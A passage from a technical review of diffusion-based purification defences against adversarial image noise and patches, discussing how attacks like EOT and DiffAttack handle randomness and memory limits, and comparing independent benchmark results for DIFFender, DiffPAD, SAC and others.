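Kang and colleagues argue that the fresh noise in each run helps a diffusion purifier resist adaptive attacks, and Fu and colleagues argue the same for DiffPAD.

Attackers usually counter a purifier's randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The typical random error in the averaged gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. *VideoPure* (2025), which describes a diffusion purifier for video, notes that EOT greatly strengthens attacks on randomised defences.

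Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 0.5. One run gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 runs gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 100 runs gives it 98% of the time. The attacker can therefore still find the right direction despite the randomness, but it takes more computation.

Optimising an attack through purification takes a lot of computing time, which is mainly a problem for testers. DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds per image, so an attack with 100 steps and 25 runs per step would need about 1.7 hours per image, not counting the time to compute gradients. Testing 512 images this way would take 36 days on a single processor, which may explain why so many published tests are limited. A real attacker may need only one patch, and 1.7 hours would do little to deter them.

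DIFFender's record on this point is unclear. The December 2023 preprint lists EOT combined with BPDA among its attacks, but its main text doesn't give the number of runs. The number matters because averaging two or three runs would leave most of the noise in place. The main text of the later version doesn't mention EOT.

The comparison on Inception-V3 gives little support to the idea that randomness protects these defences. DiffPure is random too, but it scored 10.5% and 15.2%. SAC uses no randomness when it purifies an image, and it scored four points lower than DIFFender under AdvP. The obvious difference between SAC and DiffPure is that SAC removes the patch. Patch removal probably explains DIFFender's high scores too.

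Randomness also helps an attacker who can retry. If a purifier fails on a particular patch in 10% of independent runs, someone who holds that patch up to a door camera ten times has a 65% chance of at least one failure. A deterministic purifier would produce the same output for the same image every time.

### More exact gradients through the diffusion model

The other obstacle for attackers was memory. Computing an exact gradient through a diffusion model normally requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, and early tests of DiffPure-style defences often used approximate gradients instead. DiffAttack, published in 2023, largely removes that obstacle. According to *VideoPure*, it processes the chain of denoising steps in segments, which keeps memory use constant as the chain gets longer but takes more computing time. It also adds an objective based on intermediate reconstructions,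 because gradients tend to vanish or explode over a long chain.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences that use diffusion models, concludes from this line of work that adaptive attacks can break diffusion purification when they calculate gradients through the full denoising chain. DiffPure was therefore less robust to whole-image noise than its early tests suggested.

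*DRIFT* (2025) reports similar results for two simpler defences against whole-image noise. Adaptive attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 reduced accuracy to near zero on all four classifiers tested, whether the defence was JPEG compression or BaRT, which applies a random series of image transformations.

Heavy noise can still help. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested diffusion denoising at two noise levels, and the stronger one withstood every attack tried. With the weaker one, accuracy was 46.3% under PGD but only 2.2% under a method called SIA. Neither attack included diffusion in its optimisation. Heavy noise doesn't solve the problem for patches, though, because DiffPure altered the scene badly before it removed the patch.

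That study also found that an adaptive attack became weaker when attackers ran strong diffusion while optimising their noise, apparently because the diffusion destroyed the noise. Knowing about a defence doesn't guarantee a better attack on it, so a sound evaluation tries several attacks and takes the lowest score. *VideoPure* follows this approach, with three attacks based on BPDA, one of them averaged over runs, and a fourth based on DiffAttack.

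None of these results comes from a test of a patch defence. DiffPure passes every pixel of the attacked image through the whole chain, so an attacker with exact gradients can see how each pixel affects the output. DIFFender and DiffPAD instead delete the patch before repainting, so the exact gradient through the repainting stage is zero for a fully masked patch.

Localisation is the part worth testing, and memory was never a large obstacle there for DIFFender, which locates the patch with one-step estimates, so each gradient passes through the noise predictor only once. DiffPAD's localisation takes 20 steps, still far fewer than DiffPure's 150. The remaining obstacle in both defences is the thresholding, which needs a stand-in even when the gradient through the diffusion model is exact. A good test of either defence would combine exact gradients through the localiser, several stand-ins for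 the thresholds and enough runs to average out the noise. The published adaptive results for DIFFender and DiffPAD come from less demanding tests.

### Tests by other groups

Dutta and Zhang tested five patch defences besides Jujutsu. They made their AdvP patches, which targeted the label "toaster", using only the classifier, so the attacks did not take the defences into account. The table gives the share of AdvP attacks that still produced the attacker's label, so lower is better.

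| Defence | AdvP attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% |
| SAC | 2.7% |
| Digital Watermarking | 1.4% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% |

A third of these unadapted patches got past the two diffusion defences. In the DIFFender paper, adaptive AdvP patches caused Inception-V3 to make errors of any kind on only 11.7% of images. Patch size probably explains much of the difference. Dutta and Zhang's patches were 84 pixels wide and covered about 14% of a typical 224 by 224 image. Wei's group had themselves found that DIFFender mislabelled 43.4% of images when patches covered 15%, and DiffPAD's designers hadn't tested patches covering more than 7%.

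Size doesn't explain why SAC did so much better on the same patches. Its U-Net was trained on noise-like squares 100 pixels wide, and AdvP patches of this size may have resembled its training data. The low figure for Digital Watermarking is harder to interpret, because an attack counts as a failure whenever the label isn't "toaster", so a defence that blacks out the object along with the patch would also score well.

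The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is the broadest independent adaptive test of patch defences on object detectors. They found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass many existing defences. SAC, which had lost one point of mAP in its designers' test on COCO, was easy to bypass. This fits the suspicion that the original test was too weak, but it doesn't show that the straight-through estimator was the reason.

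PAD was the only defence based on detecting or segmenting patches that stayed largely unaffected. This may be because it relies on traits that a patch needs to be effective. Zheng's group make a similar argument for defences built on properties that all patches share. Alternatively, the attack may have failed because it lacked a usable gradient. PAD recompresses the image, keeps a fixed share of the highest values and then selects regions outlined by Segment Anything, and each of these steps is hard to differentiate. LGS also once seemed to resist BPDA.

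DIFFender was less susceptible to adaptive attacks than NutNet, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the randomness of its diffusion model. But against ordinary attacks in the same benchmark, DIFFender averaged 56.2%, compared with 76.5% for NutNet. DIFFender therefore had less room to fall, and even with a smaller drop it could still score below NutNet under adaptive attacks.

DisPatch, the checkerboard defence for detectors, has so far been tested against an adaptive attack only by its designers. They gave the attacker a second objective, weighted by α, that rewards patches for keeping their pattern when the diffusion model regenerates the image. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary attack. None of the resulting patches got past DisPatch, but at α = 0.5 they also no longer worked well against the undefended detector. Without a defence, YOLOv3 scored 76.1% mAP against the adapted noise-like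 patch and 76.5% against the adapted natural-looking one, much higher than against the ordinary versions.

*DisPatch* presents this as evidence of robustness, and surviving regeneration may indeed conflict with fooling the detector. But the extra objective is a questionable proxy for the attacker's goal. It rewards a patch for looking the same after regeneration, whereas the attacker only needs the detector to fail on the regenerated image. Optimising for that directly would mean computing gradients through the diffusion model, as DiffAttack does for whole-image noise.
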